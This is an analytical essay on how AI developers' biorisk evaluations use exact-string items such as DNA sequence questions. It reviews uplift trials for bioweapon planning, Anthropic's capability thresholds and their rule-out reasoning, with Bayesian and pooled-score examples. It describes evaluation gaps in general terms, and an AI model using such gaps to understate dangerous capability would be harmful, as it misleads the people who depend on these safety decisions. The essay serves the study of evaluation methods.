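Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a smaller trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a model. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and participants could use any software they liked.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% |
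| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% |

Because the internet-only group could use sequence software too, the higher scores in the other groups reflect what the models added.

However, the groups were very small. In a group of 8 to 10, one person scoring 80% instead of 30% raises the average by 5 or 6 points. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of such tests for the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric or the range of possible scores. Without these, readers cannot tell what the scores mean or how many of the marks, if any, depended on sequences.

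Unlike the other two, the trial had separate groups using different models. Claude Opus 4 also did better on the system card's two virology tasks, but it is the stronger model in general, and comparing two models can't show whether sequence skills contributed to the better plans.

### The Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench

Questions about troubleshooting experiments might be a better guide to what people can achieve than sequence items are. Ho and Berg argue that SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench. Its questions are about troubleshooting complex virology experiments, and they often include an image of the result. They are meant to draw on practical knowledge that people can't simply look up. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

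LAB-Bench, by contrast, covers biology in general and draws on published information. Ho and Berg are particularly doubtful about its protocol questions, in which the model must find errors artificially inserted into public protocols. It is unclear whether these errors resemble the mistakes people make, and someone attempting the work could read the correct protocol instead.

This last objection has the same form as the software argument. Ho and Berg raise it about protocols, but it applies at least as well to a question about GC content, since a program that calculates GC content is as easy to find as a published protocol.

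The Virology Capabilities Test is less open to this objection, because no ordinary program can tell a user why an experiment went wrong. It also comes closer to measuring fluency. In the computer-based study, novices scored 27.7% on it with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%.

Even so, Ho and Berg are sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice tests or similar formats. They consider a poor score more informative than a good one, since a model can do well on a benchmark that leaves out the complications of real work. The later laboratory trial gives this caution some support. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test too, but those models made no clear difference to how many people completed the main tasks. This is only weak evidence against the test, because it does not cover most of what those people had to do.

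Ho and Berg note that laboratory trials can overstate uplift if the task is too simple or if the organisers provide equipment that a real attacker would struggle to get, and can understate it if the trial is short or the participants lack an attacker's motivation. The 2025 trial may have overstated uplift by providing a fully equipped laboratory, and understated it by running for just eight weeks of half-days.

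### What the studies leave open

None of the three studies reports results for the string-dependent steps alone, and none tests whether models with higher scores on sequence items help people more. No other published study seems to do either. In the two larger studies, participants could switch freely between models, so a person's result can't be matched to one model's score. There is even less evidence for chemical notation, because all three studies were about biology.

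Comparing benchmark scores with the results of several past trials is unlikely to fill the gap, because the trials differed in their tasks, their participants and what the control groups could use. Any of these differences could matter more than the model's skill with sequences. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, so a correlation between sequence scores and human success would be hard to interpret.

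### A trial that could answer the question

A more direct test would give novices a harmless design task, such as the student's plasmid for labelling a protein with green fluorescent protein. They would work with or without sequence software, and with no model, a model with a low tools-off score, or one with a high score. Grading the designs with a simulator, as in BenchBench-Cloning, would make the trial much faster and cheaper than laboratory work.

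The two models should differ only in how well they handle strings. An evaluator could do this with two versions of the same model. In one version, a hidden program would correct most of the sequence errors before the user saw the answer. In the other, the user would see the model's sequences uncorrected. Both versions would give the same advice about methods, enzymes and controls.

The rates from the earlier worked examples show what the software argument predicts. Suppose that the string step comes out right 95% of the time with software, 40% with the low-scoring version and 90% with the high-scoring one. The chance of getting everything else right is 35% with either version and 20% with no model, and people with neither software nor a model always fail at the string step. The expected success rates are:

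| | No model | Low-scoring version | High-scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sequence software | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| With sequence software, always used | 19% | 33% | 33% |

If the real results looked like this, the model's score would matter a great deal, but only to people without software. A third condition, in which software is available but nobody mentions it, would show how many novices find and use it. If half of them did, the success rate would be about 24% with the low-scoring version of the model and 32% with the high-scoring one.

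The fluency argument treats a low score as a sign of broader weakness. Comparing two versions of one model can't test this, because they differ only in how well they handle strings. An evaluator would instead need to give everyone software and compare ordinary models that have high and low tools-off scores. Suppose users of the low-scoring model got the rest of the task right 25% of the time, and users of the high-scoring model 35%. Their overall success rates would be 24% and 33%, even though software handled every string. If a similar gap appeared across many pairs of models with comparable scores on general tests, sequence items would be measuring something about a model's usefulness that software doesn't fix. If there were no gap, the scores would do little to predict what people with software can achieve.

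Such a trial would need about 85 independent attempts per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 14% and 32%. Confirming the software argument would be harder, because it predicts no difference. Showing that two groups with success rates of about 33% are within 10 points of each other would take about 380 attempts per group. Each participant could do several designs, but attempts by the same person are not independent, so the total would have to be higher.

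The same people could use both versions of the model in random order, which would reduce the effect of differences in ability. They would have to work without sequence software first, because they can't forget how to use it once they have learned. A separate group that never received the software would show how much of any later improvement came from practice.

The evaluator should also record why each design failed, such as whether someone chose the wrong joining method, copied a sequence incorrectly, or ignored a warning from the program. Software would fix most failures among users of the low-scoring version if they came from wrong letters, but not if they came from forgetting to remove the stop signal. Trained technicians could then build a sample of the designs in a laboratory to check the simulator's results, so that the check doesn't depend on how well novices can pipette.

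## How have AI developers used these items when deciding whether a model is dangerous?

Without results from such a trial, AI developers have had to judge from test scores and expert opinion whether a model is dangerous. The system cards Anthropic publishes with its models are the clearest record of how developers have used sequence items in those decisions. In 2025 Anthropic tested its models on public DNA questions without giving them any software, and the models soon matched people. By May 2026 it was instead reporting design tasks in which the model could write and run code. When Anthropic explained why it had ruled out the most serious threshold that year, it discussed scientific judgement and said little about exact strings.

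### Four tests without tools

In May 2025 Anthropic still sorted its models by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons. ASL-4 was for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. Each level had its own tests, and the ASL-3 tests for Claude Opus 4 included four parts of LAB-Bench: SeqQA, CloningScenarios, ProtocolQA (questions about laboratory protocols) and FigQA (questions about reading scientific figures). Anthropic considered these the most relevant to expert-level biological skill.

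Anthropic set a single threshold for the group, which required a model to perform at or above human level on all four parts. Claude Opus 4 did so on three, including SeqQA, but fell well short on FigQA, so it stayed below the threshold.

Under this rule, one weak score is enough to keep a model below the threshold. Opus 4's weak score was for reading figures, not for questions about DNA. Someone who wanted help with an experiment could often read the figure themselves and describe it to the model, so this failure was open to much the same objection as miscalculating GC content.

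The card's LAB-Bench entry says that the SeqQA run included no search or bioinformatics tools. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic writes that models had various tools in its automated tests, including search for knowledge questions and specialist programs for agentic tasks. Running SeqQA without tools seems inconsistent with the threshold, which refers to a "well-elicited" model. If Opus 4 had failed, the result would have been poor evidence for a rule-out, because the same model might have succeeded with Biopython. But even without software, Opus 4 matched people, so the missing tools gave no false reassurance.

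Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Its summary of the reasons gives more prominence to biosecurity experts' probing conversations with the model, and to the model's better use of tools in long tasks, than to LAB-Bench, which it doesn't single out. The planning trial also mattered because the uplift from Opus 4 was 2.53-fold, close to the 2.8-fold limit Anthropic had set for acceptable risk.

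### The same questions later in 2025

Anthropic repeated the four tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, again without search or bioinformatics tools, and put ten worked examples in the prompt. The model reached or exceeded the human baseline on three of the four. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic reported these scores:

| Part of LAB-Bench | Score | Above the human baseline? |
|---|---|---|
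| ProtocolQA | 90.7% | Yes |
| SeqQA | 85.2% | Yes |
| CloningScenarios | 75.8% | Yes |
| FigQA | 69.2% | No |

For FigQA, Anthropic gave the model a tool for cropping images, so that it could focus on one part of a figure. Cropping makes a figure's details easier to get at without supplying any biology, roughly as a sequence program does for DNA. The model had no comparable tool for SeqQA. The four scores therefore mix results obtained with and without an extra tool, and the model still did worst on FigQA, where it had one.

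Anthropic explains in the same card that the threshold for a single test is only a reference point. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer consider all the evidence together when they decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so even passing every test would not have settled the question.

In May 2025, Anthropic had already called another of its tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, saturated. Even the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the average expert on it. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic added that the test was no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. It did not say this about SeqQA in its 2025 LAB-Bench entries, though the same reasoning applies, because a test that models pass cannot show that they lack a skill. By May 2026, LAB-Bench was no longer in Anthropic's table of chemical and biological tests. Anthropic never added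 tools to SeqQA in the 2025 cards, and moved instead to other tasks that had them from the start.

### Sequence work in tasks with tools

Some of those tasks had run alongside LAB-Bench all along. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists separate scores for the sequence and protocol parts of the two long virology tasks, next to the results for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Task and model | Sequence design | Protocol design | End to end |
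|---|---|---|---|
| First task, Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| First task, Mythos Preview | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Second task, Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Second task, Mythos Preview | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

With tools, these models did at least as well on sequences as on protocols, and on the second task they lost marks only on the protocols. A year earlier, Anthropic had attributed most of its models' progress on these tasks to sequence design, but it attributed Sonnet 4.5's gain on the first task to better protocols.

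In every row, the end-to-end score equals the product of the other two, after rounding. If Anthropic calculates it that way, poor sequence design could have supported a rule-out by itself. A model with 0.40 for sequences and 0.94 for protocols would score 0.38 overall, below Anthropic's 2025 rule-out limit of 50% for these tasks. Failure in sequence design would also have been better evidence than a failure on SeqQA, because the model had software and still got the design wrong.

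A second group of six tasks, each a short project in computational biology, informed the decision about ASL-4. The model had programs for aligning sequences, predicting the effects of mutations and predicting how proteins fold. Scoring below a task's lower limit counted towards ruling out ASL-4. Sonnet 4.5 scored clearly below that limit on three of the six tasks, and Opus 4.5 passed only three. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass all six.

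In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic warned that models could score very highly on some of these tasks without the intended skill, by searching the literature or recalling it from training. This makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the opposite of the tokenization problem and the safer error for a developer trying to rule out danger.

Anthropic gave reasons similar to the fluency argument for another test, which it introduced with Opus 4.5. The model had to process raw DNA or RNA sequencing data and answer questions about the results. Anthropic wrote that a model unable to speed up experts at basic biology tasks would be unlikely to cross the ASL-4 threshold. Opus 4.5 scored 0.732 and people with relevant PhDs scored 0.623 on the questions that both attempted. Even if this argument is sound, it applies only to a model that fails the test, and Opus 4.5 passed.

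After Opus 4.6 also passed the six tasks, the case against ASL-4 rested mainly on expert assessments and a trial with human participants. More than a dozen experts questioned the model and found that it sped up research but had poor strategic judgement, invented citations and was overconfident. In the trial, participants who used it to write a protocol made an average of 6.6 critical errors. Anthropic's threshold for concern was 1.8 or fewer, down from 4.5 for Opus 4.5, so the result was reassuring by either standard.

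### CB-1 and CB-2

By the time of the Opus 4.8 card in May 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known kinds of weapon and use them to catastrophic effect. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs, could use the model in place of the rare specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind perhaps a few hundred such specialists worldwide.

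Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 could provide specific, actionable CB-1 help, and applied strong safeguards. It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 because it was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which had not reached it either. The limitations it had found in Mythos Preview were in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses were worth pursuing, not in reading or writing exact strings.

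Anthropic divided its automated tests the same way. For CB-1, it used the two long virology tasks, the Virology Capabilities Test, and a test related to DNA-order screening. For CB-2, it used two tasks built with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Both involve predicting what a sequence does.

These tests include no notation questions. In 2025 Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own for these decisions and relied partly on analysis by government institutes. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 posed no greater chemical risk than Mythos Preview because Opus 4.8 was no more capable on the biological tests or on a separate organic chemistry test. Chemistry specialists who had questioned Mythos Preview found it good at pulling together published work but sometimes careless in its reasoning. There is no record that any trouble with SMILES affected Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.8.

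### The RNA design task

In one of the two CB-2 tasks, the model receives a small set of unfamiliar RNA sequences, a measurement of how well each one functions, and little other information. It has to find a pattern, predict the results for a second set of sequences, and then propose new ones that should function as well as possible. The data are unpublished, so the model can't have seen the answers in training.

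Every letter matters in this task, but it is very different from writing a reverse complement. The model can use standard scientific Python libraries and a powerful processor, so code can do the counting and comparing, and tokenization should make little difference. The hard part is choosing a suitable statistical model and deciding how far to trust it when designing something new.

Since 2018, Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from among the strongest American candidates for jobs that combine biology with machine learning. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each AI model made eight attempts, with two hours of tool use and one million tokens. Anthropic considered a result notable if the model's average beat 75% of the people, and more notable if it beat the best of them.

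Predictions received a score called Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same items. If *d* is the difference between an item's true and predicted rank, and there are *n* items with no ties, then:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

A model can have a high rank correlation overall and still be unable to tell the best designs from good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Suppose a model ranks 100 sequences perfectly except that it reverses the top five. Its correlation is still 0.9998, though on those five sequences alone it would be −1.

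Something like this happened with Opus 4.8.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Prediction, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| Median design | 6.84 | 8.98 |

Across all sequences, Opus 4.8's predictions were better than those of 90% of the people. But it ranked the top sequences no better than chance, and its designs fell short of the first benchmark. Anthropic concluded that the model did not match the best people at design, though it might match them at prediction.

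Anthropic calls the task an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for the ability to design new biological sequences, so failing it would be evidence against that ability even though passing would not establish it. Mythos Preview's average beat the 75th percentile of the human participants, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's card. Anthropic still decided, based on the judgements described above, that the model had not reached CB-2.

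*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to how Anthropic extended that conclusion to the newer model. It argues that Opus 4.8 can be treated as no more dangerous than Mythos Preview only if it is no better on any relevant measure, and it was better at predicting RNA function. The logic is right, but the example is weak, because Opus 4.8 led by only 0.018 and Mythos Preview was ahead on the other three measures in the table. Anthropic's claim also covered only the tests most relevant to CB-2.

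### What a specialist program added

The other CB-2 task comes closest, of those in these cards, to testing how much software helps with sequences. It concerns AAV, a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver genes. The model must predict which of 1,000 small changes to the virus's protein shell would still let the shell form and package DNA. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen change that works above a randomly chosen change that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

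Anthropic ran the task under five conditions, all of which gave the model a powerful processor and standard machine-learning software. In one, the model also had ESM-2, an existing program trained on protein sequences. In three, it was given a collection of sequences and told to train such a program itself.

| Condition | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| No specialist program or training data | 0.798 | 0.837 |
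| ESM-2 supplied | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Train a program on general protein data | 0.748 | 0.834 |
| Train a program on AAV data | 0.783 | 0.827 |
| Train a program on both | 0.746 | 0.833 |

The ready-made program narrowed the gap between the models from 0.039 to 0.013, much as tools did on SeqQA2. The gap widened when the models had to build the program themselves. In all three of those conditions, Opus 4.8 did worse than with no training data, while Mythos Preview barely changed. If a developer had reported only one row, readers could have concluded that the models were almost equal or far apart, depending on the row.

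Anthropic kept both tasks as its automated tests for CB-2 in the card for Claude Opus 5, which it published in July 2026.

### The review of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either, though it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2, but they thought the evidence was thin. Most of it came from experts who judged the model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

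The reviewers' criticism of the automated evidence was that, on the RNA task, people had an estimated 2 to 10 times the resources of the model. A million tokens cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices for a related model, Claude Fable 5.1. Two to three hours of work by a person with the right skills costs $300 to $750, at the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers' estimate is lower than these prices alone would suggest, perhaps because the model also had computing time. They asked Anthropic to raise the token limit or to publish how the score changes as the token budget grows.

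An experiment in the Opus 4.8 card suggests that the limit mattered. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight earlier reports on the same task with their scores, both models did better. Because they received examples as well as a bigger budget, the experiment can't show which of the two helped. But it does show that the models could beat their standard scores, which weakens any argument that uses those scores to rule out a dangerous capability.

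The reviewers also objected that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the chemical and biological findings before release. Anthropic did report that METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested for other risks. The reviewers found no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. The RNA task is older than that, because Anthropic had already used it for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces a later release, which has its own system card.

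### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has also used LAB-Bench, but to test a different skill. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that OpenAI's report on the o3 model included ProtocolQA, rewritten so that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. OpenAI wanted to make the test harder and more realistic. Anthropic used the multiple-choice version in the same year, so the two companies' ProtocolQA scores could not be compared directly.

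The protocol and troubleshooting questions in OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 are also closer to fluency than to string operations. OpenAI's clearest use of a string-heavy test was in promoting GPT-Rosalind to scientists, when it cited the model's progress on CloningQA. A good score on complete cloning designs can also be cited elsewhere as a reason for caution.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, takes another approach. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists three biology benchmarks: the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice set on hazardous knowledge called WMDP, and BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. None of them is mainly a test of exact sequences or chemical notation, although xAI counts determining a DNA sequence as part of the design stage in its account of how someone might make a biological weapon. The framework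 sets no required score on any of the three.

xAI sets numerical limits on two other things. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The MASK limit is part of xAI's separate plans for loss of control over AI and is unrelated to weapons knowledge.

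The first limit concerns whether the model declines to answer, so a model could meet it however well or badly it translates DNA. This avoids the need to interpret failures on sequence items, but makes the whole assessment depend on the safeguards. If a model answered 5% of restricted questions and its answers were independent, someone who asked 20 different ones would get at least one answer about 64% of the time. xAI said in August 2025 that it planned to add thresholds for other benchmarks. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which followed in December, contains the same two limits and the same plan.

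### What the reports leave out

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profit groups and AI companies before writing STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. The standard doesn't assess the quality of the tests themselves. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the developers that publish such results, and find that the reports are inconsistent in the details they give. Many don't adequately explain how the developer ran the tests or how the results affected its decision. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability, its safeguards or the testers' failure to draw out what it can do.

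Several of the STREAM questions bear directly on sequence items. Applied to the LAB-Bench entry for Claude Opus 4.5, they give a mixed result.

| What STREAM asks for | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| The result that would support rule-in or rule-out | A threshold, but no statement of which it supports |
| The number of questions | Not given |
| The type of question | Multiple choice |
| An example question and answer | None |
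| How the developer elicited the model's best performance | Worked examples, extended reasoning, no search or biology tools, a cropping tool for figures |
| Results under other conditions | None for SeqQA |
| Who the human participants were | Not described |

Anthropic was clear about tool access, which matters most for these items. The more serious omission is a second run with software for comparison. Opus 4.5 got about 15% of the SeqQA questions wrong, and without that run, nobody can tell how many of those errors would have mattered to someone with Biopython.

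Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and results because they are sensitive, though it shares its full assessment with some outside partners. It also says it relies on a probabilistic model to estimate what test results imply about real-world uplift. A reader who has only the scores cannot reproduce that estimate or work out how much a different SeqQA result would have changed the decision.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. The body could check, without publishing any of the questions, whether the wrong answers on a sequence test were copying errors or mistakes in biology.

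## How should a capability threshold treat items that depend on exact strings?

Ho and Berg come closest to a published rule for interpreting these scores. They write that a poor result on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, while a good result is "highly ambiguous". A model that can't answer the questions presumably can't help much with laboratory work, but one that can answer them may still be of little use there. On this view, benchmarks are better for ruling out risk than for confirming it. Ho and Berg suggest that this is partly why Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before the model had definitely reached the threshold, since its scores were no longer poor enough to be reassuring.

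The first half of the claim depends on the assumption that a model fails because it lacks something a user would need from it. That assumption is often false when a model without tools fails a string item (one that uses sequences or notation), because tokenization may have caused the failure and the user may have Biopython to process sequences. Ho and Berg discuss biology benchmarks in general and do not consider this case.

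### When a poor score is not reassuring

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, reject the first half of the claim for every kind of test. They argue that a test can prove a model has at least a certain level of ability but can never prove it has no more than that, because extra training or better software might turn a failure into a success. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type in a cybersecurity test. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding (software that supplies tools and organises the model's work), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

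Barnett and Thiergart set a lower standard for misuse by people, requiring only that evaluators be better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do. Testing string items without tools doesn't meet even this standard if the attacker has Biopython and the evaluator withheld it.

*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends checking whether a model that fails a task can succeed after brief extra training on it. For items that depend on exact strings, letting the model run code is a similar check that takes less effort. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns cyberattacks, adds that proxy tasks should reflect real-world conditions and that scores on them should correlate with the dangerous capability. A question about GC content that the model must answer without tools doesn't reflect real conditions, and nobody has shown that correlation for such questions.

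How much a failure should reassure a developer depends on how often a capable model would fail too. Suppose the developer starts with a 0.30 probability that the model is capable, meaning that it gives enough uplift to reach the threshold. An incapable model fails the test 90% of the time, and a capable one fails with probability *f*. After a failure, Bayes' rule gives:

P(capable after a failure) = (0.30 × *f*) / (0.30 × *f* + 0.70 × 0.90)

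If tokenization makes a capable model fail half the time, the result is 0.15 / 0.78, or 0.19. If a capable model with tools fails only 5% of the time, the result is 0.015 / 0.645, or 0.02. These inputs are hypothetical.

| Test | Capable model fails | Incapable model fails | P(capable) after a failure | P(capable) after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools-off | 50% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tools-on | 5% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
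| Tools-on, but software does most of the work | 5% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.40 |

In the tools-off test, the asymmetry is the opposite of what Ho and Berg's rule assumes. A pass moves the developer's estimate far from 0.30, and a failure moves it much less. Their rule best fits the last row, where software lets many incapable models pass. A failure there is still reassuring, but a pass raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.40.

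Adding more tools-off questions does little to fix this. Two failures on independent tests would lower the probability to 0.12, but if one tokenizer causes both failures, the second adds almost no evidence.

A developer could estimate *f* by giving the same items to models it already considers capable on other evidence. For example, Anthropic has judged that Claude Opus 4.8 can provide CB-1 help, so its failure rate on the items without tools would give an estimate of *f*. With the other numbers above, a failure would bring the probability under 0.05 only if *f* were below about 11%. This check is an inference from the calculation, not a published proposal.

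### The cost of each mistake

Whether 0.19 is low enough depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a developer wrongly rules a model out, it releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, and it can't take the model back if anyone can download it. If it wrongly rules a model in, it pays for unnecessary safeguards, which may also block honest biologists' questions.

Suppose the first mistake costs *R* times as much as the second. Safeguards are then worthwhile when:

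P(capable) > 1 / (1 + *R*)

If *R* is 3, the cutoff is 0.25, and the developer could do without the safeguards after either kind of failure. If *R* is 20, the cutoff is about 0.05, so the developer would need safeguards after a tools-off failure (0.19) but not after a tools-on failure (0.02). If *R* is 50, it would need them in both cases. For any *R* between about 4 and 42, the decision depends on whether the evaluator let the model use tools.

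Published policies don't provide a value for *R*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of 12 companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments partly rely on capability tests for highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

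Developers may also benefit from testing biological risks too lightly, as Ho and Berg point out, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delays. A test without tools is simpler to run and more likely to produce a low score. If developers can use that score to rule out a dangerous capability, the threshold gives them an incentive to test weakly, even if nobody intends to cheat.

### How a pooled score can flip

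Combining string items with other questions in a single score hides the problem. Suppose a test has 30 string items and 70 other questions about protocols and troubleshooting, and the developer sets the threshold at 75% of the total. A model that answers 80% of the other questions correctly gets 56 points from them, so it reaches the threshold only if it also answers at least 19 of the string items correctly.

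| String items correct | Other questions correct | Total | Reaches 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 30 (40%) | 56 of 70 (80%) | 68% | No |
| 27 of 30 (90%) | 56 of 70 (80%) | 83% | Yes |

Code execution alone might account for the difference. The model's knowledge of protocols is the same in both rows, but the developer would judge the model to be below the threshold in one and above it in the other.

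The share of string items also matters. If the test had 10 of them and 90 other questions, the model that scored 40% on string items would score 76% overall and reach the threshold. The test's makers may have had no particular reason to include 30 string items instead of 10, especially if a program generated them from templates.

A pooled score can even rank two models in the wrong order. A second model that gets 90% of the string items but only 70% of the others would score 76%, above the threshold. The first model does better on the items that software can't solve, but its score of 68% puts it below the threshold.

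In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, meaning how well a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. In 61% of the benchmarks, that ability had several parts. They recommend measuring the parts separately and checking whether wrong answers reflect a lack of the intended ability or something else.

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that a total score can also understate risk. A model may fail 75% of the questions in a set, but the score understates the risk if the 25% it gets right together cover one complete task. They also warn that when a single ability affects 10 or 20 questions, an improvement in that ability has an outsized effect on the total. This might apply to thirty string items, because a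 model that got better at reading characters could score higher on all of them.

Even a large collection of tests is unlikely to average out the errors that tokenization causes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that many separate measurements should give a better estimate of an ability than any single benchmark. But averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, and tokenization tends to lower scores on every string item.

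Kearns also found that a standard statistical method for extracting abilities from benchmark scores largely measured model size. This weakens one possible defence of string items, that they correlate with design skill. Large models may do better at both simply because they are large.

### When one weak task blocks the threshold

Keeping the scores separate doesn't help if the threshold then requires a good result on all of them, as Anthropic's 2025 rule for LAB-Bench did by requiring human-level performance on all four parts. Such a requirement makes some sense only for skills that the user can't get elsewhere, which excludes writing a reverse complement. A laboratory project can fail at its weakest step, so a model that lacks one of those skills might not be enough to complete it.

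Suppose that a capable model passes each of three tests 95% of the time and a string test taken without tools 50% of the time. An incapable model passes each of the four tests 10% of the time. The results are independent, and the developer again starts from a 0.30 probability that the model is capable.

| Rule | Capable model reaches the threshold | P(capable) if the model falls short |
|---|---|---|
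| Pass all four, string test tools-off | 43% | 0.20 |
| Pass all four, string test tools-on (95%) | 81% | 0.07 |
| Pass any three of four, string test tools-off | 93% | 0.03 |

When the string test is run tools-off, requiring a model to pass all four tests misses more than half of the capable models. A model that fails this requirement is about as likely to be capable as one that failed a single tools-off test, even though the developer also ran three good tests. Adding more tests would cause the requirement to miss even more capable models. If a capable model had a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests, it would pass all ten only 60% of the time.

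Requiring any three passes works well here, but it would also let a model reach the threshold without an indispensable skill, such as choosing a workable method. A developer using this rule would need to decide beforehand which failures a user could easily make up for. Neither alternative comes from a published proposal for these items.

In BenchBench-Cloning, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest overall scores but failed one task for a reason other than lack of ability. The task asked for the smallest set of DNA pieces that could settle a question, and four were enough. Both systems designed eight pieces in every attempt and failed every time, while most of the other systems submitted four and passed. Sivakumar and colleagues were right to mark the larger sets wrong, given the instructions, but the two best systems would have missed a threshold that required success on this task.

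When a threshold uses an average across tasks, failing one task does not automatically keep a model below it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) bases its threshold for troubleshooting protocols on human experts' average error rate across two benchmarks, 41.3%. The models it tested came close to this figure with little elicitation, and it infers that they might already have passed the threshold under better conditions. Treating a near miss on a weak test as a possible pass is more cautious than using it to rule out the capability. But an average of unlike tests has the same weakness as a pooled score, and would be a poor choice if one of the tests consisted of exact-string items.

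### Comparing developers

A tools-off threshold also treats developers unequally if their models use different tokenizers. The experiment by Kalamkar and colleagues showed that changing only the vocabulary can greatly change a model's score on chemical notation. Two companies with equally knowledgeable models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the same threshold. A company could also move its own model across the threshold by changing the tokenizer, without intending to make the model more or less dangerous.

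Comparisons matter because outsiders have few other ways to judge one company's model against another's. Ho and Berg found that readers rarely learn how one company's model performs on another company's test, apart from public benchmarks that models had largely mastered.

Giving every model tools removes much of the tokenizer's effect, but differences in scaffolding may affect scores instead. Sivakumar and colleagues ran most systems in their developers' own software, which shows each system closer to its best but means the comparison also reflects the software. Bean and colleagues recommend building a necessary tool into the benchmark itself, so that scores don't depend on who ran the test. For string items, evaluators could run every model once with the same basic programs and once with its developer's own scaffolding. The first result would be fairer for comparing models, and the second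 would be better for deciding whether one of them is dangerous, though this division is an inference from Bean and colleagues' advice.

### How long a tools-off rule-out lasts

Ruling out a capability based on tests without tools is wrong from the start for users who already rely on sequence software. It may be right for a novice who would otherwise copy the model's answer, until the developer adds code execution to the product. The model in the pooled example could then go from 68% to 83% without further training. If the developer releases the model for download, users can connect it to tools immediately.

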